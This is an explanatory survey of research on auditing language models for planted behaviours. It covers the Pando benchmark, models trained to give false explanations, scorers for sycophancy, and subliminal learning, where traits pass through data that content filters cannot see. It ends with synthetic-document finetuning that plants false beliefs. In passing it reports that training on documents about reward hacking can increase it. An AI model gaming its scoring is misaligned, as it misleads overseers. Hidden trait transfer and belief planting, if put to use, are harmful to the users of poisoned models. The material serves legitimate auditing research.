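Ten answers are usually enough to identify a depth-1 rule but not a depth-3 rule. Even an agent that knows the rule uses three fields, and that every numeric split lies exactly in the middle, has about 7,000 different rules to choose from. There are 120 ways to choose three fields from ten. Each choice divides the cars into eight equal groups, and the limit of 40% to 60% means that exactly four groups get a yes. The total of 7,000 is what remains after removing duplicates. A rule unrelated to the planted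 one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so about seven wrong rules should fit. Related rules are more likely to fit, and there are many more candidates when the agent doesn't know the thresholds.

Even an agent that knew the right three fields and the thresholds would, on average, have no example from about two of the eight groups. Each group has a (7/8)¹⁰, or 26%, chance of containing none of the ten cars.

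In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the planted rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. Even with a white-box tool, GPT-5.1 missed horsepower and concluded that the model approved white front-wheel-drive cars and rejected all others. This rule correctly predicted 75% of the other decisions. It would score the same on the tree in the table above, where it errs in two of the eight groups. Results also depend partly on chance. When Wang and colleagues ran one agent five times on the same depth-3 model, it never found the planted rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%.

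### When asking the model is enough

A third of the Pando models learned to answer only yes or no. Another third learned to add a true reason, such as "yes, because drivetrain = FWD". The rest learned to give the right decision with a false reason. The training program took the false reason from another random tree of the same depth that shares no field with the planted one. Such a model might reject a car because of its horsepower but cite the number of seats. To get a reason, an agent begins the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model write the next ten tokens.

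Zhong and colleagues designed these conditions to deal with what they call the elicitation confounder. If questioning alone can reveal a planted behaviour, an auditor with a white-box tool may succeed because of the questioning, and the success is wrongly attributed to the tool. The worry is realistic because Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that a black-box technique did best in every setting of their benchmark of planted secrets.

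Unequal access can also distort a comparison. In the personal recap *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a team member objects that AuditBench gave a black-box auditor a large budget but gave an auditor with sparse autoencoders only the results from 50 fixed prompts. In Pando, every agent works from the same ten inputs.

The team also proves a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the explanation that the model gives when asked, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's decision about it. Write Acc*(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has D and V, and Acc*(D, V, W) for the best one that also has the tool's output. Then

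0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about Y for somebody who already has D, V and X.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right side, the best predictor picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between its probability of yes and one half. Learning W can increase that distance by at most the amount it changes the probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average change according to how much information W provides. To raise the best possible accuracy by five percentage points, a tool must therefore supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information per decision, compared with the 0.69 nats carried by the answer to a fair yes-or-no question.

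If the model's explanation already determines its decision, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. This is the elicitation confounder in formal terms. When I is above zero, the bound gives only an upper limit on the improvement. A tool may supply information without raising accuracy, for instance by making a predictor more confident in answers it would have given anyway. A real agent may also fail to use the information. So a tool's failure on Pando does not prove that its output is uninformative. The team did not estimate I for any tool.

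The experiments also differ from the theorem because they measure what W adds to D alone, rather than to D and V together, since the agents with white-box tools did not see the model's explanation. In addition, the theorem's ideal predictor could learn even from a false explanation. In Pando, a false explanation never cites a field from the true rule, so a predictor that knew this could rule out the cited fields, but GPT-5.1 did not know it.

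### What each tool added

The simplest white-box tool in the comparison uses gradients to measure how strongly small changes in each field's tokens affect the gap between the model's scores for yes and no. RelP (relevance patching) does the same with modified rules for tracing influence back through the layers. Sparse autoencoders re-express the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a short description such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing links such features into a graph from the input to the answer.

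The table gives the percentage of the ninety decisions that the agents predicted correctly, averaged over all scenarios and depths. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
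| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. RelP came close, and every other tool was at least six points behind. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradients added a little under three points and RelP added about four or five. The other white-box tools did not reliably help. Believing false explanations lowered performance by about two points.

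Asking the models helped very slightly even when they had never been trained on explanations. The recap attributes this to the kind of inference that Treutlein and colleagues studied, so "no explanation" refers to the training, and such a model may still be able to explain its behaviour a little.

Accuracy differed greatly between depths. Without explanations, RelP raised it from 83.9% to 90.4% at depth 2, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% at depth 4, where random guessing gets 50%. The agents still identified many of the right fields with RelP at depth 4. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each agent's written rule against those in the planted rule, penalising both missing and wrong fields. At depth 4, RelP raised this score from 34.0 to 56.7.

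A depth-4 tree has sixteen groups, and ten examples leave more than half of them uncovered on average. Even an agent that knew every field and threshold would have to guess in the uncovered groups, and would score about 74%.

The team also wrote a program that uses no language model and does not examine the internals of the models being studied. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten answers, and takes the majority prediction of the rest for each new input. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where it practically equalled RelP. Better reasoning about the ten answers could therefore have provided some of RelP's advantage over GPT-5.1 working from those answers alone, without any white-box access. The comparison is slightly unfair to RelP, because the program was built on the information that the rule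 was a tree, which GPT-5.1 did not have. RelP was also better than the program at identifying the right fields.

Poor use of the tools' output could have caused the failures, so Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code work on improving an agent. It tried 78 versions over about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best version beat RelP by only one or two points, mostly by presenting the same information more clearly and checking candidate rules against the ten answers. Versions that used sparse autoencoders, attention weights or raw activations did not help.

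### Which field it is, and whether it matters

Zhong and colleagues used 80 of the car models to try to find out why tools with full access to a model's activations add nothing to ten yes-or-no answers. For each of the five fields with two values, they scored how important each tool made the field appear on a given car, then measured what those scores varied with. A score can depend on which field it belongs to, on the field's value for that car, or on whether the field is part of the model's rule. Only the last helps an auditor find the rule.

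| Share of variation explained by | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The descriptions of the most distinctive sparse autoencoder features mentioned a car's condition about 110 times per car when the rule ignored condition and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned colour in either case. By contrast, RelP's score for condition rose from 2.5 to 9.0 when the rule used it.

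Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools show what the model represents about its task, and only the gradient methods show how it uses that information. A list of features about a used BMW would look much the same whether or not the model's output depends on the car being used rather than new.

This explains the logit lens results well, along with the sparse autoencoder results based on its most distinctive features. It explains less about the features ranked by gradient, which the main comparison used for the sparse autoencoder. Their scores depended on neither the field nor the rule. The analysis does not cover circuit tracing.

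### Does failure on an easy rule carry over?

Zhong and colleagues treat Pando's difficulty as a lower bound on the difficulty of a real audit. But some differences between the two make a real audit easier, so the bound may not hold.

Much of Pando's difficulty comes from limiting the auditor to ten random examples. A real auditor who can run the model could take a single car, change one field at a time, and watch when the answer changes. With enough such questions, a depth-3 rule is easy to find without any white-box tool. The limit is reasonable for comparing tools, but we can learn little from it about how hard an audit has to be.

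Planted rules may also be an unusually poor match for some tools. The team used sparse autoencoders that others had trained on the starting model, before any of the rules existed. Their dictionaries are unlikely to contain a feature for black all-wheel-drive cars with more than 350 horsepower, though they might already contain one for a behaviour the model acquired in pretraining. The recap gives cost and fair comparison as the main reasons for not adapting the tools, along with a worry that training them on relevant data would give away more of the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues later retrained 80 of the models by another method, the logit lens's success rate changed, so a failure may partly reflect how the team built the models.

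How well an auditing tool works also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders recovered the word. A tool that translates activations into words is well suited to finding a word, but no single word expresses a decision's dependence on three fields.

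A more direct check is to try such tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the team renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour.

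Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier work, but that success did not carry over to natural behaviour. For sparse autoencoders, the result agrees with Pando's negative one. This fits the recap's advice to trust Pando's negative results more than its positive ones. Pando's design favours gradients because each fact about a car occupies its own few words, while the causes of real behaviour are seldom so separate. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, the logit lens or circuit tracing, so the evidence on natural behaviour covers only part of Pando's ranking.

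The reasons for failure also look similar. One of the three tools describes activations in plain language, and its output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that one caused the other.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they found were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations for a tool to detect. They still advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive at most. The lower-bound argument is strongest for causal claims about which part of an input drives a decision. A tool that cannot identify the three facts that decide a car purchase is a poor guide to what caused a mistake in a long conversation, though it may still be good at finding a hidden word.

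## Specifying a property with a scoring function

A short program can check whether a model has applied a decision tree correctly, but not whether a response shows sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), warmth or a political slant, because these properties have no exact formula. Researchers therefore define each property with a scoring function s(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number for how strongly the response shows the property. If the scorer gives ordinary thank-yous high scores for sycophancy, they enter the training data as examples of it, and the model learns to write them.

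Sometimes an existing formula measures something close enough. When Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained models to sound conversational, they scored text by its Flesch reading ease:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text with 12 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 85, while text with 20 words and 1.6 syllables scores about 51. Marquardt and Brule found the score a good indicator of how natural a text would sound in conversation, but a string of blunt three-word sentences would also score very well.

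### Where the score comes from

Most scorers are models. A classifier learns from labelled texts and returns the probability that a new text has the property. Classifiers suit properties that people mostly agree on how to label, such as the language of a reply.

A judge is a general language model with written grading instructions, called a rubric. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judges to grade emotional support. For each aspect of a conversation, the judge received a definition and a scale from 1 to 10, and had to return a whole-number score and a supporting quotation. One aspect was advice restraint, or knowing when not to give advice. Its score fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine aspects fell by only 0.32. A builder who specified "good emotional support"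 by the average would hardly have noticed the drop in advice restraint.

A reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. It gives each response a score r and estimates the probability that people prefer response a to response b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a threshold chosen for one reward model can't be carried over to another. The score also reflects whatever else the raters liked, such as longer answers.

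A projection scores a text by the activations it produces in a model. The best-known version uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and compares two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector v is the difference between the two group means. A text with mean activation h then has the score

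s = h · v / ‖v‖

which measures how far its activations lie in the direction of the trait. The model only has to read the text, so researchers can score a whole dataset before training on it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies such scores to the post-training data of several open models to test whether preference data is the main source of sycophancy. The preference data scored higher than the supervised data only for OLMo 3. The gap was larger with activations from the base model (0.062 for preference data and 0.031 for supervised data) than with activations from the final model (0.066 and 0.052). A score of zero is the average training example for the model version that supplied the activations, so the scores can only rank datasets, not measure how much sycophancy each contains.

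The directions seem fairly stable. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early in pretraining can still steer the finished chat model. But a model can have a direction without the corresponding behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, Phi-3-medium acquired a clear internal representation of a bias towards one answer letter, which a projection would have detected, but it did not choose that letter more often.

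### From scores to a training set

The simplest use of a scorer is to keep every text that meets a threshold. *Persona Dosing* (2026) had a model answer 20 questions under instructions to display a trait, kept the responses that scored at least 50 for that trait, and sampled 150 of them, with repeats if fewer than 150 qualified.

The threshold sets how strongly each selected example shows the property. The mixing share, the proportion of such examples in the whole training set, sets how often the model sees it. Suppose a judge scores flattery from 0 to 100, and a model with instructions to flatter has written 10,000 responses. Of these, 4,000 score at least 50 and average 70, while 1,500 score at least 75 and average 85. Neutral responses average 10. For a training set of 5,000 examples, the builder could choose any of these combinations:

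| Threshold | Mixing share | Flattering examples | Average score of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 1,500 | 28 |
| 75 | 30% | 1,500 | 32.5 |
| 75 | 24% | 1,200 | 28 |

The first and last sets have the same average dose, but the last has fewer and stronger examples, so the two may produce different models. With a threshold of 75, a share of 30% uses every qualifying response, so for a larger share the builder would have to generate more text, repeat examples or lower the threshold.

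For preference training, the scorer scores two responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response. Because the prompt is the same, the difference in score can't come from the topic, though it can still come from length or tone.

Builders can also filter a model's own samples over several rounds. In each round, they sample many responses, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, the top tenth average about 66. A model that learned to match them would start the next round with that average. But some responses are kept because the scorer overrates them, so each round also trains the model on the scorer's mistakes.

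### How much data it takes

Marquardt and Brule needed only 100 examples, each showing the conversational style in full, to get more than 90% of responses over their passing score in most configurations of a small Llama model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a very different dose-response curve for a model trained on randomly chosen pairs from a general preference dataset. Sycophancy rose with the number of pairs, and the model needed at least 75,000 to become as sycophantic as the existing DPO model. Over 70% of the dataset could therefore be removed without reducing sycophancy. The paper calls sycophancy a "diffuse signal", meaning that a small amount of data does not induce it and simple filtering does not easily remove it.

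A higher share of examples that show the property can weaken the result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained models on examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird species and receives a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. They then asked the models general questions and had a judge count the replies that showed a nineteenth-century persona. Models trained on 600 such examples alone showed the persona in at most 10% of their replies to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice received a current bird name, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4B, but stayed low for other users. The number of archaic examples also mattered. With only 100 of them in a training set of the same total size, Gemma reached just 7.7%.

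Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression with a penalty on large weights. In an example with invented numbers, the bird-naming task is a feature of strength 3 with weight u, and Michael's name is a feature of strength 1 with weight v. If every example contains both, training requires only that 3u + v = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so on an unrelated question from Michael, his name adds only 0.1 towards the old-fashioned style. The examples with James and Alice contain the task without the style, so they require 3u = 0. Then v has to be 1, and Michael's name alone is enough to produce the style.

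A builder who first tries out the property-bearing examples by themselves could therefore conclude, wrongly, that they are too weak to use.

### Selecting pairs by log-probability

If a property is spread thinly over a dataset, researchers can look for the examples that contribute most. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, specify the property with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each preference pair by how much the system prompt s increases a model's preference for the chosen response a over the rejected response b:

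score = [ log p(a|x,s) − log p(b|x,s) ] − [ log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) ]

If the difference in log-probability is 2 without the instruction and 5 with it, the pair scores 3. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a model on them with DPO, without the system prompt. If the method works, the model behaves as though it had been given the instruction.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a related comparison to score warmth. The score measures how much more probable a text is under GPT-2 after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said".

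Logit-linear selection rests on the finding that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately linear in the following sense:

log p(y|x,s) ≈ ⟨ψ(x,y), φ(s)⟩

One vector, ψ, stands for the prompt and response, another, φ, for the system prompt, and the brackets denote their dot product. The score of a pair is then approximately

⟨ψ(x,a) − ψ(x,b), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩

where ∅ means no system prompt. Each pair has a direction, the behaviour has a direction, and the score measures how well they agree.

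Aden-Ali and colleagues put the number of dimensions at around 10,000. Two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about ±0.01. Suppose someone selects 25,000 pairs whose vectors have unit length and a cosine of +0.01 with the behaviour, but are otherwise random. Their components along the behaviour add up to 250, while the other components largely cancel, leaving a length of about √25,000, or 158. The sum therefore has a cosine of about 0.85 with the behaviour, even though a reader would see no connection in any single pair.

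Shetty's (2026) slides on the same work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describe selecting the top tenth of Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, after removing every example directly related to the target. When asked about personal budgeting, one resulting model produced a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". In another experiment, a model learned to answer in Spanish from data that contained no Spanish.

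Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried the method on sycophancy. They used the small model OLMo-2-1B to select the 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000, that best matched an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, and trained five models on them. After this training, a user's stated belief influenced all five models' answers to factual questions more than it had before, and more than it did after training on random pairs. Four of the five models were unrelated to OLMo-2-1B.

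The theory behind this transfer assumes that different models share roughly the same ψ and that fine-tuning barely changes it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by Shetty, adds that such training is best understood as strengthening tendencies a model already has. The method also requires a selector whose probabilities respond to the instruction, so it suits sycophancy or writing in Spanish better than a behaviour that no prompt can bring out.

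### Traits that no content scorer can see

The same reasoning helps explain subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. In the usual version, a teacher model with a system prompt telling it to love owls, for instance, continues lists of numbers. Researchers fine-tune a student model on these lists and then ask for its favourite animal. The student names the owl more often than before fine-tuning, although the lists contain only numbers.

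Lists written under the instruction are, on average, more probable with it than without it:

average of [ log p(y|x,s) − log p(y|x) ] ≥ 0

The left side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only if the instruction has no effect on the numbers. Hu and colleagues measured an average loss on such lists from Qwen2.5-7B of 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the original prompt. The trait is therefore measurable in the data, but only by someone who already has the right instruction to test.

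Reading the lists does not reveal the animal. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini propose system prompts that might explain the data, showing it examples and the scores of its earlier proposals. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Their method, which optimises a set of vectors in place of the system prompt and then has the model put the vectors into words, identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

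The strength of the effect varies greatly. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) removed every example that mentioned the target animal before training. The model's probability of naming the animal still rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 for Llama-3-8B, and it did not rise for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the teacher wrote solutions to maths problems instead of number lists, Gemma-3-4B's probability rose by 13.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts often failed to stop the transfer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied most strongly early in training, reduced the average rise on number lists from 3.0 points to 0.2.

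Data can carry the trait even when a student trained on it fails to pick it up. Hu and colleagues' method recovered the animal even from lists that hardly changed the Llama students. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to those students' system prompts, in both training and testing, the trait did transfer.

Clarke and colleagues found a rise and fall in this setting too. They mixed number lists for Michael, written by a teacher instructed to answer only in German, with ordinary lists for other users. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the student answered Michael's everyday questions in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists came from the German teacher, and never when none or all of them did. The fall does not always occur, since Gemma-3-4B reached 74% in one run with 100,000 lists, all from the German teacher. A language classifier would have found no German in the training data,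 whatever share of the lists came from that teacher.

Filtering machine-written texts with a judge may therefore leave in traits of the model that wrote them, if the rubric does not cover those traits. The risk is highest when the writer and the trained model share a starting model. Using a different writer makes transfer less likely, but Hu and colleagues note that traits can still cross between models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Yanagisawa and colleagues also trained control models on text that the same teacher wrote without the instruction, which separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

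### Scoring the trained model instead of the text

A high-scoring text is useful only if training on it changes the model as intended. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore score each text by its estimated effect on the trained model. They choose a target Φ, which can be any number that depends smoothly on that model's parameters. A generator, Llama 3.2 Instruct, paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model trains on the paraphrases. Each paraphrase has a weight wᵢ in the training loss, set to 1, and its score is the derivative of Φ with respect to that weight. The score estimates how much Φ would increase if the paraphrase had slightly more weight in training. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to produce higher-scoring texts, and the cycle repeats.

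For one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the score is

∂Φ/∂wᵢ = −η ∇Φ · ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on paraphrase i. A text scores well if the parameter change that makes it more probable also raises Φ. This simple version failed in the experiments. The team had to calculate the scores for Adam, a more elaborate optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and some targets also needed scores that took many training steps into account.

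Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed a 21-by-21 block of its output weights so that the signs of the changes formed a scannable QR code. The generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases in each of 200 rounds, and the team ran the experiment only once. In a smaller version, the changes spelled "67" and the paraphrases still looked normal, so a scorer that judges only what a text says would have had no basis for selecting them.

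When the target was a low loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to paraphrase in that language, though its prompt never mentioned translation. Rewarding the generator directly with a language classifier's probability did not work reliably, and neither did the other simpler methods. In the rare runs where one of them reached the right language, the generator soon repeated only a few words.

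A judge's grade cannot serve directly as Φ, because the judge grades sampled text and sampling has no derivative. To install sycophancy this way, a builder would need a differentiable substitute, such as the loss on a collection of sycophantic replies or a projection onto a persona vector. That substitute, with any faults it has, would then be the definition of sycophancy. Thrush and colleagues did not try to install a character trait, so how well their method would install one remains open.

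### When the scorer also grades the result

Marquardt and Brule used the Flesch score both to select their data and to grade their models. An answer needed a score of at least 75 to enter the training data, and a trained model's answer needed at least 60 to pass. The high pass rates show that the models learned to write text with a high Flesch score, but they are much weaker evidence that the models sound natural in conversation. The researchers also compared the meaning of the answers with reference answers. That comparison would detect a model that had lost its knowledge, but not one that had learned to answer in stilted fragments.

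With a judge, the circularity is harder to notice. If the judge scores warmth as sycophancy, it selects warm responses, the model learns to be warm, and the judge then gives it high sycophancy scores, so the training appears to have worked. Grading again with the same judge would not reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one judge differed by about 0.1 on their ten-point scale, while judges from different model families differed by about 1.4. The two kinds of disagreement were almost unrelated. A second judge from another family is therefore a much better check than a repeat run, though two judges can still share a mistake.

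Researchers can also check the judge against human ratings. *Persona Cartography* (2026), which describes adapters that strengthen or weaken five personality traits, uses a judge calibrated against a human-validated panel. But human ratings are an unreliable standard for subjective properties. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 between human raters of emotional support. Their judges' agreement with people was 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better.

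Judges agree more when the rubric is more exact. When Huang and colleagues rewrote their rubric so that judges counted specific things, disagreement among strong judges fell by 85%, although a small Qwen model hardly improved. Agreement doesn't show that the rubric measures the right thing, since any two programs agree perfectly on a text's Flesch score whether or not that score measures the intended property.

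Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, describe a fairly consistent measure that was negatively correlated with the behaviour it was meant to predict. They gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and morality in people. The models' answers were reasonably stable under small changes of wording, though less so when the team reversed the order of the options. The team then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users. Models that scored higher for sexism and racism on the questionnaires tended to show less of the corresponding bias in these tasks. A builder who selected or graded models by questionnaire could have ended up with the opposite of the intended property.

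A rubric can also be tested on responders whose order the researchers know in advance. For advice restraint, they might instruct one responder only to listen, another to make a suggestion when asked, and so on up to a fifth that starts with a list of things to do. Five responders can be ranked in 120 ways, so a rubric unrelated to advice restraint would rarely produce the right ranking. Huang and colleagues ran a test of this type with what they call synthetic model organisms, and the rubric's scores matched 13 of 16 predictions about the ranking. If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of being right, at least 13 would be right about 1% of the time, but predictions about the same responders are unlikely to be independent. If the responders also differ more sharply than real models do, a rubric may pass the test but still miss a slight increase in unwanted advice after fine-tuning.

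## Turning the specification into training

Once researchers have fixed a property, they still have to choose what kind of text will teach it. Most use conversations that show the property, pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, or documents from a world in which the property holds. A set of false facts about baking cakes is useful for comparing these forms, because it is harmless and researchers have taught it in all three. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used eight facts:

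| False fact | Usual advice |
|---|---|
| Set the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) | 350°F (about 175°C) |
| Bake for 45 minutes at 450°F | 25 to 35 minutes at 350°F |
| Add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract | 1 to 2 teaspoons |
| Use butter straight from the freezer | Softened butter |
| Add olive oil and vinegar for moisture | Sour cream, buttermilk or yogurt |
| Finish the batter with boiling water | Milk or water at room temperature |
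| Put the hot cake in the freezer | Cool it in the tin, then on a rack |
| Serve within 15 to 20 minutes of baking | Serve once it has fully cooled |

### One false fact, three kinds of training example

In demonstration training, the model learns from example conversations. For example, a user asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge, and the assistant recommends 450°F and adds some advice about tins and shelves. Training makes the whole answer more probable. The temperature is only a few tokens, and every token counts equally in the loss, so the model also learns the writer's tone, length and layout. The loss doesn't depend on why the assistant gives the answer, so a model that believed 450°F was correct would fit the example just as well as one that deliberately gave bad advice.

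Demonstrations suit behaviour that is visible in a conversation, such as flattery or a fixed format. They also suit behaviour with a trigger, because builders can add conversations where the trigger is absent and the assistant behaves normally. How far the behaviour will spread is harder to predict. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further in meaning from the training topics, but it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

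A preference pair contains the same question with two answers, which can be identical except that the preferred one says 450°F and the rejected one 350°F. Write s for the words before the temperature and t for the words after it. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, and s cancels out of it:

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = log [ p(450|x,s) / p(350|x,s) ] + log [ p(t|x,s,450) / p(t|x,s,350) ]

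If the rest of the answer is about equally likely after either number, the second term is close to zero. The loss then acts almost entirely on the false fact rather than on the tone and layout that the answers share.

But the loss depends only on the odds between the two answers. Suppose the starting model says 350°F with a probability of 90% and 450°F with a probability of 1%. Training might lower 350°F to 9% and raise 450°F to 90%, as intended. It might instead leave 450°F at 1% and cut 350°F to 0.1%, so that the model almost always names another temperature. The odds of 450°F against 350°F rise 900-fold in both cases, so the loss is the same. Builders therefore have to check that the model states the false fact, and not just that it has stopped stating the true one.

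Preference pairs work well for training leanings, where the altered response can stay close to the ordinary one. Szablewski and colleagues also used them to install a preference for Italian food, for example by rewriting the preferred responses in an existing dataset. They first tried swapping the labels on pairs where only the rejected response showed the behaviour. They gave this up because it works only for behaviours already in the data and reverses judgements that raters had made for other reasons, such as safety. For the false facts about cakes, they generated new pairs. In one version, they mixed these into the preference data from the post-training of OLMo 2, an open model. The new pairs made up about 2.4% of 378,301 pairs. Training on this mixture approximates what would have happened if the original data had contained the false facts.

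A synthetic document is standalone text with no user or assistant turns. It might be a magazine profile of a bakery that keeps its ovens at 450°F, or an appliance manual that lists 450°F as the cake setting. The loss covers every token, as in pretraining, and trains the model to predict text from a world where cakes bake at that temperature. This training doesn't directly constrain what the assistant says when somebody asks for a recipe, so the model could in principle learn only that documents of this kind mention 450°F.

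In practice, the content of documents often does carry over to the assistant, so documents suit facts with too many consequences to demonstrate one by one. An oven temperature, for example, affects recipes, kitchen safety rules and energy bills. Documents can also change how a model behaves, though not always in the expected direction. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored but did not demonstrate it, and found that this could make the behaviour either more or less common (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

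Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models trained in the different forms stated the false facts about equally often. They measured this with the behaviour rate, which is the share of responses to 435 questions about cake in which a judge found the false fact.

| Training data | OLMo 2 1B: examples | Behaviour rate | Gemma 3 1B: examples | Behaviour rate |
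|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2% | 0 | 2.8% |
| Demonstrations | 3,584 | 30.6% | 2,700 | 28.7% |
| Preference pairs | 2,688 | 28.5% | 384 | 29.9% |
| Documents | 960 | 23.4% | 224 | 31.0% |

Both models needed fewer documents than examples of any other kind. Documents are usually longer than answers, though, so they may not be more effective per word. One model needed seven times as many pairs as the other, so a count that works for one starting model is a poor guide to another. None of these models stated a false cake fact in more than 0.3% of answers to unrelated questions.

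### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

The cake facts come from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, who set out a procedure for producing such documents in bulk:

1. The researchers provide a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. For the cakes, it would cover the hot oven and the frozen butter, along with reasons why bakers use them.
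2. They reduce this description to a list of key facts.
3. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as a textbook or a news article.
4. The model expands each type into ideas for particular documents.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It criticises each draft and rewrites it to make it more realistic and consistent.

The team then fine-tunes a chat model on the resulting documents as if they were more pretraining data, usually making a single pass over 40,000 of them.

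The long description in the first step helps settle questions that a bare claim leaves open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether a year on Earth would still last 365 days. Documents that were inconsistent on this point would undermine one another.

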